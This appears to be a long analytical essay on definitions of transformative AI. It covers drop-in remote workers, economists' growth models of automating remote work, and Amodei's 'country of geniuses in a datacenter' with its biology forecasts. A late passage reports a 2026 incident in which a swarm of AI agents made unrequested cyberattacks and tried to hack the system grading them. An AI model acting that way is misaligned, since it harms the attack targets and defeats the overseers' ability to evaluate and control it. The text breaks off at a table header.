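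AI has made the most progress on handling long tasks, at least in software, and on absorbing whatever a firm has written down. A single attempt is often cheap, but it is unclear whether AI is cheaper than a person once failures and checking are included. AI is still unreliable at using visual software, noticing things nobody asked about and knowing when to ask questions. It shows little sign yet of learning on the job in Patel's sense. AI has therefore partly reached the endpoint for separate, well-specified tasks, and for a few jobs that consist almost entirely of such tasks. It is not close for "all jobs that could be done remotely", although the July 2026 results show that this can change quickly.

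The gap may also close unevenly. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from one working week to three months, the length of Mann's longer trial, in about 13 months, or around the end of 2027. But few three-month jobs consist of a single three-month task. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many remote jobs are more like that, except that a person gets better at the problems along the way, and a longer horizon would not show whether an AI does too.

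## How much would the economy grow if AI could do all remote work?

AI can do only some remote work so far, but economists have already estimated what would happen if it could do all of it. Their results depend on what share of work can be done remotely, and estimates of that share vary. The best-known estimate is from 2020, when Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman studied how many Americans could work from home during the pandemic. According to Epoch AI, they took nearly 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and used workers' survey answers to rule out jobs that people couldn't do at home, such as those where workers rarely used email, dealt with violent people every week or worked outdoors every day. They concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages.

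Matthew Barnett made a new count for Epoch AI to see what computer-using AI agents might take over. He had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample himself. The model labeled 34% of tasks as remote, which looks close to 37%. But all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were remote in only 18%. Remote tasks do cluster in certain jobs. If they were scattered at random, all five would be remote in only about 0.5% of occupations (0.34⁵). Even so, more than half of remote tasks probably belong to jobs that also need someone in person.

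The two counts can differ for a property manager who does leases, budgets and email at a computer but also walks through the building every week. This job might well count as remote under the survey questions, but one in-person task among the top five is enough to fail Barnett's test. Barnett himself attributes the difference to the pandemic, which he says lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job remotely. For example, doctors saw patients by video, which was better than not seeing them but not the same as an in-person examination.

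The counts also apply to different kinds of AI. A drop-in remote worker would replace people in fully remote jobs, perhaps 13% of occupations on the strict count. An AI that could do all remote *tasks* would also do parts of other jobs, such as a nurse's record keeping, while the nurse still cared for patients. Barnett's estimate of the effect on output is about tasks, so it covers more work than a drop-in worker would replace directly.

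### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI's estimate uses a standard equation from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

*Y* = *A*[*αR*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the economy's output, *R* is the amount of remote work and *N* is the amount of all other work. *A* is general productivity, which raises output from any given amount of work. The weight *α* says how much remote work matters at the start, and Barnett sets it at 0.34, his share of tasks. The last symbol, *ρ*, says how well one kind of work can stand in for the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution:

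*σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, employers use about *σ*% more of it relative to other work. When *σ* is above 1, they buy so much more that remote work's share of total income rises even as its price falls, and when *σ* is below 1, its share shrinks. Barnett illustrates the shrinking case with farming, which machines made much more productive. People wanted only so much more food, and farming is now 1–2% of American output. His example of a rising share is British textiles, which grew into a key part of the economy after powered looms and spinning machines made cloth production much more productive.

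If *A*, *R* and *N* all start at 1, output is 1 for any value of *σ*. Suppose AI then multiplies remote work by 100 and changes nothing else.

- If *σ* = 0.5, then *ρ* = −1, and output is (0.34/100 + 0.66)^−1, or about 1.5. Dividing 0.34 by 100 almost removes remote work as a constraint, but the 0.66 for other work hasn't changed, and it now determines nearly the whole result.
- If *σ* = 1, then *ρ* = 0 and the equation turns into *Y* = *R*^0.34 × *N*^0.66. Output is 100^0.34, or about 4.8.
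- If *σ* = 10, then *ρ* = 0.9, and output is (0.34 × 63.1 + 0.66)^(1/0.9), or about 31.

Barnett also assumes that about half of the people AI displaces take up non-remote work. If remote workers were 34% of the workforce, 17% of the workforce would move, and the non-remote group would grow from 66% to 83%, raising *N* by a factor of 1.26. With *σ* = 0.5, this lifts output from 1.5 to about 1.9, which is the "doubling" in Barnett's most conservative scenario.

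| *σ* | Output, remote work × 100 | Same, with half of displaced workers moving | Remote work × 1,000, half moving | Remote work's share of income (first column's case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 12 | 34% |
| 10 | 31 | 31 | about 300 | 97% |

Barnett thinks remote labor could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if data centers ran tens of billions of digital workers. In the top row, going from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing to output, and most of the gain beyond 1.5 comes from people changing jobs. In the bottom row, the same increase multiplies output by another factor of ten, and what the displaced workers do hardly matters.

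He thinks the high-*σ* scenario is more likely and that a tenfold expansion of the American economy is probable. If that took a decade, growth would average more than 25% a year, close to the 30% that some forecasters use as a mark of transformative AI. A doubling over a decade is about 7% a year, which is below even the 10% threshold. But the calculation doesn't include how long either expansion would take. The rise in output would also be one-time, so growth would fall back once the economy had absorbed it unless something else kept growing.

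### Can remote work replace other work?

Barnett's main evidence for a high *σ* is the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working remotely in early 2020, and output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. The recession was severe, but economists had mostly expected worse, and much of the drop may have come from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Barnett reasons that the switch should have done far more damage if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He fitted the equation to American data since 2008 and got *σ* = 12.9, but he advises readers not to take that figure seriously.

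But most of these people changed where they worked, not what they did. If an accountant can do the same job from home, that shows accounting could be done remotely all along. It doesn't show that more accounting could make up for fewer plumbers. Meanwhile, farms, hospitals and power stations kept running with people on site. Epoch AI discusses this alternative reading and argues that its conclusion still holds. If so much work could always be done remotely, AI could take over a larger share of the economy, so the effect would be enormous either way.

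The equation doesn't support this when *σ* is low. At *σ* = 0.5, unlimited remote work multiplies output by 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* is the remote share. Output would double with a share of 50%, but would grow tenfold only with a share of 90%. A larger share helps, but it can't make up for a low elasticity. Barnett also concedes that official output figures may have missed a drop in quality, such as worse care when doctors see patients by video.

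His other evidence concerns skilled and unskilled labor, which economists have studied for much longer. A review of 682 estimates of the elasticity from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, but that the true figure might be nearer 4 because journals tended to publish the lower estimates. At *σ* = 4, a hundredfold increase in remote work would raise output about 26 times, not much less than at *σ* = 10. But skilled work is not the same as remote work. Surgeons and dentists have degrees but work with their hands, and many customer service agents work at a screen without a degree.

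A deeper problem is that different values of *σ* imply very different economies only after a larger increase in remote work than anyone has observed. If remote work merely doubled, output would rise by about 20% at *σ* = 0.5 and about 33% at *σ* = 10, a fairly small gap for such different elasticities. The CES function assumes that *σ* is the same for the first doubling as for a hundredfold increase, which simplifies the mathematics but is not obviously true. Twice as many engineers and analysts might save a good deal of labor on building sites, but it is harder to believe that a hundred times as many could substitute for almost all of it.

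Barnett bases his lower bound of 0.5 on food, which people need no matter how much else they have. Some substitution is possible even with food, because richer people spend more on better food rather than just buying enough calories. He calls this the most pessimistic comparison he can think of, though some economists are more pessimistic.

### The bottleneck argument

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects its effect on growth to come slowly because production depends on "weak links". Brittle rubber seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though it was a marvel of engineering. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers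 can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person has to decide which matrix to invert. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to this idea.

Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti put numbers on it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks currently account for a share *s* of the economy, and *σ* is below 1, then

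output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

This is Barnett's equation with *R* set to infinity, which makes the remote-work term vanish. Jones and Tonetti put everything a remote worker could do at half of labor's income, or about a third of GDP, which is close to the 31% of GDP that Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages would come to. The two sides agree on the mathematics and roughly on how much work is remote, but they disagree about *σ*.

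At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity, *σ* = 0.3, infinite remote work would raise GDP by only 18%. GDP would be 1.5 times its present size at *σ* = 0.5, 3.4 times at *σ* = 0.75 and infinite at *σ* = 1. Software makes up 2% of the economy, and an infinite supply of it would add about 2% to GDP at *σ* = 0.5. Jones has since published an illustration in which AI replaces all cognitive labor and that labor makes up half of the economy's inputs. GDP rises by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the illustration. The share is larger than for remote work but the gain is almost the same, which implies an even lower elasticity. The formula gives 19% when *σ* = 0.2.

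These figures leave out workers who change jobs. If half of Barnett's displaced workers moved to non-remote work, the gain at *σ* = 0.3 would be about 50% instead of 20%, since output in this case is proportional to the amount of non-remote work. The 50% is probably too high, because Barnett's function contains only labor, and new builders and nurses would also need tools, vehicles and buildings. Still, how easily people can retrain may matter more in a bottlenecked economy than how good the AI is.

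The evidence for a low *σ* comes partly from studies of capital and labor in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between the two at around 0.3, and newer papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the published estimates include firms' ability to respond to expensive labor by giving more tasks to machines. Spending on computers also fits a low *σ*. The share of income going to computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, but it has so far followed the pattern of farming rather than textiles, falling to 3.0% even though chips have improved enormously.

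That last fact may count for less than it seems to. Computers needed people to tell them what to do, and the people were the weak link. An AI that could do all remote work would by definition be able to decide what to compute. The remaining weak links would be physical tasks and anything else that needs a person on site, and twenty-five years of data on computer prices don't show how much those tasks would limit growth. Neither side has a reliable estimate of how easily remote work can substitute for in-person work. Barnett distrusts his own estimate of 12.9 and also borrows a figure for graduates and non-graduates, while Jones and Tonetti borrow one for machines and people. Depending on the figure used, the result ranges from a fifth more output to thirty times as much.

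At *σ* = 10, if remote work increased a hundredfold, everyone who builds, farms, cleans and cares for people would together earn only 3% of total income. For that to happen, employers would have to be almost indifferent to a shortage of these workers, which is hard to reconcile with how people live.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation keeps spreading, to research as well as to production. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but never given them new tasks. (They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic".) In the simulation, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes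 infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones (2026) shows growth in this faster case climbing to 13%.

### Which work would stay scarce?

The CES function treats all non-remote work as equally hard to do without. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo separates the work that growth depends on from the rest. He calls a task "bottleneck work" if output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of that task or the task's value rises without limit. His likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. "Supplementary work" is work that people value but can stay fixed while the economy grows, such as crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

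In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work. Until then, computing power and human skill multiply each other, so a shortage of people limits the gain from more computers. Afterward they add together, and a person's work is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, although people still earn wages. Some supplementary work may stay with people forever because it isn't worth the computing power. The paper presents this as a possibility, though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that AI won't automate most human work.

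The result doesn't apply to AI that can do only remote work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can also control machines well enough to do physical work. Design and customer support, which he gives as examples of work that isn't essential to growth, are mostly remote. His examples of bottlenecks include food, energy, maintenance and delivery, which need a great deal of physical work. An AI confined to a computer might therefore take over much of the inessential work but leave many of the bottlenecks in place.

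Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what happens if AI can never do some essential physical tasks. The title refers to the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than mathematics. Labor then keeps a fixed share of income, *β*, and output grows at

(1 − *β*) × growth in computing power + *β* × (growth in the workforce + growth in workers' productivity)

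With *β* at one half, a constant workforce and computing power growing at about 20% a year, output would still grow by about 10% a year. That is much faster than is possible in Jones and Tonetti's model when people remain essential to some tasks, because Bara assumes that *σ* = 1 between cognitive and physical work. At that value, the permanent bottleneck slows growth but doesn't stop it. With a lower *σ*, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which physical work expanded or improved.

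Bara also gives an example in which physical work is possible for AI but takes ten million times as much computing power. In this example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

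### Ways around the bottleneck

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), but expects robots that can do general physical labor around the end of this decade. People would then no longer be the weak link, so the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work would stop mattering. Energy and other physical constraints would limit growth instead. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

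This is a reasonable reply to Jones and Tonetti, who are forecasting the economy as a whole. But it doesn't show how much growth would come from automating remote work alone, because it adds the automation of physical work. It also assumes that METR's time-horizon trend extends to physical work, although METR found AI far weaker even at visual work on a computer.

A better reply, for the endpoint itself, is that remote work includes most of the work of inventing things. Engineers design robots, prefabricated houses and more productive crops largely at a computer. With enough of these engineers, each hour of physical work might produce much more, or robots might replace it. In Barnett's equation this would raise *A*, which his scenarios hold constant. Epoch AI considers that assumption conservative because the economy seems to have increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs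 more than doubles output, since more people have more ideas and everyone can use them.

However, to get from the conservative scenario's 1.9-fold expansion to a tenfold one, productivity (*A*) would have to rise by a factor of 5.3. Over a decade, that is 18% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% for American businesses since 1950, by Jones and Tonetti's figures. Their model already includes automated research, which weak links also slow down, though how much they do so is a separate question.

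Some other models keep the bottlenecks but still produce faster growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that help AI do that task, and sometimes related ones. If the economy can also keep adding machines, growth becomes explosive even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, though wages eventually stagnate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. In both models AI keeps taking over new tasks, so an AI that did all remote work but never moved beyond it would not produce this result.

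Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, note that AI might need to do only some tasks for output to grow without limit, if the remaining tasks are supplementary rather than bottlenecks. They add that scarce materials, land and energy could still hold back growth after AI had replaced all labor.

### What the endpoint leaves undecided

AI that can do all remote work could thus produce a one-time gain of a fifth in output or an economy more than ten times as large. Besides what the AI can do, the size of the effect depends on how well remote work substitutes for physical work, where displaced workers go, how many copies of the AI the available chips can run, and whether the AI's inventions loosen the physical limits on growth. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will be able to do all remote work but disagree about whether it would be transformative.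 Output is also an incomplete measure of the effect. Conversable Economist suggests that extra decades of healthy life, if AI research could provide them, might matter more to people than the growth.

Some of the uncertainty should shrink before AI can do all remote work. As AI makes remote work cheaper, statisticians could track the share of national income that goes to it, whether people or AI systems do the work. A falling share would suggest that the elasticity is below 1, as in farming, while a rising share would suggest that it is above 1, as in textiles, and would support the larger estimates. This evidence would be imperfect, since AI companies may charge far more or less than their costs, and the elasticity could change as the quantities grow. But it would be more direct evidence about remote work than either side has now.

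## What does "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" specify?

A drop-in remote worker has to match an ordinary employee. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a much more demanding endpoint, AI that outperforms the best scientists and runs in millions of copies. He calls it "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" an imprecise term that has picked up too much science fiction and hype, and he summarizes the definition as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." The definition sets the starting point for his prediction that, within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that would otherwise have taken 50 to 100 years.

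### Six properties

Amodei first specifies that powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Some of his examples are testable, such as proving an open theorem or writing difficult software from scratch. He also mentions writing extremely good novels, for which there is no agreed test.

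The comparison with Nobel winners is hard to apply. Committees award the prize for a discovery, which may have depended on luck or a well-equipped laboratory, so "Nobel Prize winner" isn't a fixed level of intelligence. Mathematics, programming and engineering don't have a Nobel Prize. "Most relevant fields" also leaves open which fields count, much like the "most" in OpenAI's charter.

Powerful AI also has every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It is easy to check whether a system has these. Amodei adds that the AI uses them with more skill than the most capable people in the world, whether it is ordering materials, directing experiments or making videos. Taken literally, this is stricter than his condition on intelligence, because a system may fall short of a Nobel winner in a few fields but must beat the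 best person at everything people do through a computer. That is hard to check for tasks such as ordering laboratory supplies, where nobody knows who the best person is.

The AI can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. METR's time horizons measure something close to this. Amodei doesn't say whether he means the time the AI would take or the time a person would take. The difference is large, because a week of the AI's work at 10 to 100 times human speed would take a person between ten weeks and two years. He later tracked progress toward powerful AI with METR's figures, though, and these count human hours. He also gives no success rate. Failing half the time is tolerable when looking for a proof, since a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but not when running a trial on patients.

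Powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. That depends on the laboratory as well as the AI, because software can't operate a bench where people fill every test tube by hand. Amodei answers that the AI could also tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students.

The number and speed of the copies are the easiest properties to measure. The computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the speed on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Because this part of the definition concerns hardware, an equally clever model trained on computers with room for only 50,000 copies would not count as powerful AI. In an hour, a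 million copies do as much thinking as 10 million people at the low end of the speed range and 100 million at the high end. These figures cover only the speed of thought, and Amodei notes that the copies may still have to wait for slow software or for the physical world.

Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as people would, perhaps with groups specially trained for particular jobs. Researchers can measure whether a hundred copies get more done than one, but "as people would" is a looser standard because how well people collaborate varies widely.

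An outsider could check an AI's interfaces, the number of copies and their speed without imagining an ideal person. The length of tasks is measurable once someone picks a success rate. The rest of the definition compares AI with the best human scientist, the best remote worker or a good team. The definition sets no limit on cost.

### From research workforce to rival power

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition, then asks readers to imagine advising a major state on national security when a literal country of 50 million geniuses appears around 2027. The adviser would have to ask what the new country wants, whether terrorists could hire its people, whether a dictator or a company controls it, and how it would affect other countries' economies even if it were peaceful. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call it the most serious national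 security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

The thought experiment differs from the definition. The 2024 geniuses are smarter than Nobel winners in *most* relevant fields, while all 50 million of the new ones are much more capable than any Nobel winner, statesman or technologist. This adds political skill, which is worrying. The definition also describes copies that can work independently on whatever people give them, whereas a country has a government and interests of its own. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect here, since the AI's motives could be anything from complete obedience to something alien. Within a few pages, he also gives its speed as 10 to 100 times human speed, then as hundreds of times, and then as ten "cognitive actions" for each of ours.

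Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage as a warning about AI with the power of a nation-state. Fortune's *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the essay's supposition as a forecast, under a headline that gave "every AI cluster" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel winners.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) expects powerful AI if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI as developers use more computing power, continue for another year or two. In 2024 he had thought it could come as early as 2026. He now imagines 100 million geniuses, up from 50 million, and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general scientific progress. Science, the focus of the 2024 essay, gets a tenth of the total. He doesn't derive either figure, but his argument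 doesn't depend on the exact number, since 5 million would presumably worry a security adviser too.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks such a country would not solve every problem within days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He finds it equally implausible that existing data or social obstacles would keep it from adding much, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

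To find a position between these extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help. The "marginal return" to pilots is the benefit of adding one more while everything else stays the same. He proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

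Amodei lists five things that may be scarce even when intelligence is abundant. The first is speed in the outside world, since greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may also be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2^10 is about 1,000. Laws, habits and governments also hold technologies back; he mentions nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, the laws of physics limit how fast anything can travel, how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy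 a computation can use.

Many of these limits loosen with time. Clever researchers could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or improve clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects severe bottlenecks at first, but he thinks intelligence will make it increasingly possible to get around them, except where physics forbids it. Charles Jones applies a similar idea, "weak links", to the whole economy, but Amodei expects many of these bottlenecks to ease within a few years.

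The framework is a good way to ask the question, but it is hard to quantify. Economists can measure the return to one more hour of labor, but intelligence has no comparable unit. The country of geniuses would also make researchers smarter, more numerous and faster at once, and a task may benefit from one of these but not the others. For example, a million average mathematicians might never find a proof that needs one brilliant idea, while screening a million molecules takes numbers and speed but very little brilliance.

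Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. In a 2024 footnote, he said this would probably happen but matter less than people might imagine, because even much smarter AI would have to wait for everything else. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The statements are compatible because the footnote concerned the effect on science outside AI. But Amodei now considers the acceleration itself dangerous enough to call for a slowdown.

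### The compressed 21st century

Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he went into AI, makes his most detailed argument about biology. It goes roughly like this:

1. A few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and new kinds of microscope.
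2. If there were many more talented and creative researchers, they would make these discoveries at least ten times as often.
3. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.
4. Almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from them.
5. Powerful AI would therefore bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

Ten discoveries a year for 5 to 10 years makes 50 to 100, as many as biologists would make in 50 to 100 years at the present rate. But if these discoveries account for half of progress and nothing else speeds up, progress as a whole would be 5.5 times as fast (half of it at ten times the old rate and half at the old rate), and 5 to 10 years would bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. To reach the full 50 to 100 years, the other half has to speed up tenfold too, so Amodei's estimate depends on the claim that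 this other half mostly follows from the discoveries.

He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". It might include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic diseases, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, which is a larger drop than the current trend would produce in a century. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 years, and 95% in almost 150 years.

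Amodei expects progress to be only ten times faster because he thinks every discovery has a minimum delay. If a new technique needs four rounds of animal experiments and each takes six months, no number of geniuses could finish it in a year. In five years, though, they could finish as many such projects as the laboratories had room for. He is therefore very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year but open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though the second rate is at least as fast.

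### Is biology short of genius or of experiments?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that more and better researchers would make the big discoveries ten times as often. If biologists are mainly waiting for cells to grow, adding a million more biologists would not speed up discovery much.

Amodei gives several reasons to think insight is what's scarce. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than a lucky find after a long search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but he says they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and few people believed in them, so large budgets can't have been essential.

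This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. People who make one big discovery also get more money, better equipment and better students, which helps them make the next. The delay in understanding CRISPR also came partly from a shortage of insight and partly from a shortage of data. Biologists reported the strange repeating DNA sequences in 1987 but only showed experimentally in 2007 that they were part of an immune system, and gene editing followed about five years later. Several groups had guessed the function in 2005 by matching the sequences to virus DNA in databases. An AI might well have made that match sooner, but not before other biologists had sequenced the viruses.

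Amodei accepts many of the reasons some biologists give for doubting that AI will change their field. Experiments on animals take months, and experiments on people take years. Clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of others are rare, and more analysis can't repair bad data. But he replies that these biologists picture AI as a tool for analyzing data. He describes powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things.

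The reply gives AI a wider role but doesn't add any laboratories. Making ten times as many discoveries in today's laboratories would require each experiment to contribute ten times as much. Even with three times as many laboratories, each experiment would have to contribute more than three times as much. That isn't absurd, since badly chosen experiments are common and Amodei expects AI to choose better ones. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It does save biologists many experiments, but it learned from protein structures that other biologists had spent decades working out in the laboratory.

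Clinical trials are a separate obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients in its trial, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. On this basis he allows about a year for each new drug.

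By June 2026 he was more worried about approvals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he writes that a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through American or European regulation, and warns that, without reform, AI will "jam or overload" the system. At that pace, a drug that AI designed at the start of the period the prediction covers would reach patients near the end of it, and one designed in the fourth year would reach them after it ended. The prediction therefore depends on regulators changing their rules, or on drugs so effective that they qualify for faster approval.

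### Would AI ask new questions?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a different doubt about the tenfold claim. He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher because he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he argued that people make the same mistake about AI when they think of Einstein as a scaled-up good student. Copernicus put the sun at the center against everything he had learned, which Wolf calls his training dataset. Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers" because AI companies train models to give the answers people already accept.

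Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most of scientific progress, but he doubts that AI will make them. The benchmarks that impress people, such as FrontierMath, consist of very hard questions with known answers. He would rather test whether a model can challenge what it has learned or find a question that opens a new line of research. He suggests training a model without knowledge of some recent discovery and seeing whether it starts asking the right questions. He admits that this is difficult in practice because developers train models on nearly everything people have written.

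Amodei and Wolf both cite CRISPR, Amodei to show that smarter people would have connected known facts sooner, and Wolf as an example of someone asking whether a familiar thing might have an entirely different use. Amodei has the better case, because nobody had to reject an accepted theory to edit genes with CRISPR. Most of the other advances on his list, such as microscopes, genome sequencing and the use of light to switch neurons on, also added to what biologists knew without overturning it. Wolf's objection is more serious for a field like fundamental physics, where progress may require giving up an assumption that every textbook shares. It has some force in biology too, because developing mRNA vaccines took years of persistence while other scientists withheld support, and a researcher who tends to agree with everyone would have stopped.

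People could also ask the questions themselves. A biologist with an unpopular hunch would get much further with a thousand AI assistants than with two graduate students. This would speed up science without meeting Amodei's definition, but the number of people with good hunches would limit the gain.

### A million copies of one model

A country of 50 million people contains 50 million different upbringings. Copies of a single model have had the same one. Suppose that each of 1,000 scientists has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain idea. If their chances are independent, somebody will almost certainly think of it. If they are all copies that think of exactly the same things, the chance is still 1%. Checking each other's work runs into the same difficulty. With an average correlation of *r* between the errors of any two judges, *n* equally good judges are worth only

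*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For a million copies and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to ten.

Amodei makes this point himself, but about safety. He doubts that many AI systems could keep one another in check, because people vary enormously, while AI companies share training methods that may fail in the same way everywhere, and all systems may even derive from a handful of base models. If that is a reason to doubt that AIs would catch each other's dangerous behavior, it applies equally to their scientific mistakes.

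His definition partly answers the objection, since it allows for groups of copies with different training. Companies can also give copies different instructions and reading, and models generate text partly at random, so two copies rarely produce the same text. How much variety this creates is an empirical question. Variety matters little for much of research, because once someone has an idea, a team has to write the code, run the controls and rule out the alternatives, and identical workers can do that well. The objection is strongest for the rare discoveries that the compressed century depends on.

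Similarity may also make copies cooperate in ways that people don't. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" and says that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

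### The definition and the AI of late 2026

AI has come closest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

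These results meet the example in Amodei's definition, proving unsolved theorems. The Navier–Stokes work also shows many copies solving one problem together. If none sat idle, the agents worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time work. At 10 to 100 times human speed, that would equal 4,400 to 44,000 years of a person's work. Still, 10,000 agents are only 1% of a million, and mathematics is an unusually easy subject for a large team because a proof checker can confirm each step, so no agent has to trust another's judgment.

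Wolf had said in advance that an elegant AI proof wouldn't count, so the new proofs don't refute him. He compared such a proof to a brilliant move in Go, and the breakthrough he has in mind to inventing Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. People posed both of these problems long ago, and there is even a dispute about who chose the method for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. But Wolf also claimed in 2025 that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts and were mostly filling gaps between things people knew. That claim no longer holds. For mathematics, his standard is a link between separate fields that starts a new area of research, and mathematicians may need years to decide whether any of the new proofs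 has done that.

| Property | Where AI met it by late 2026 | Where it fell short, or evidence was lacking |
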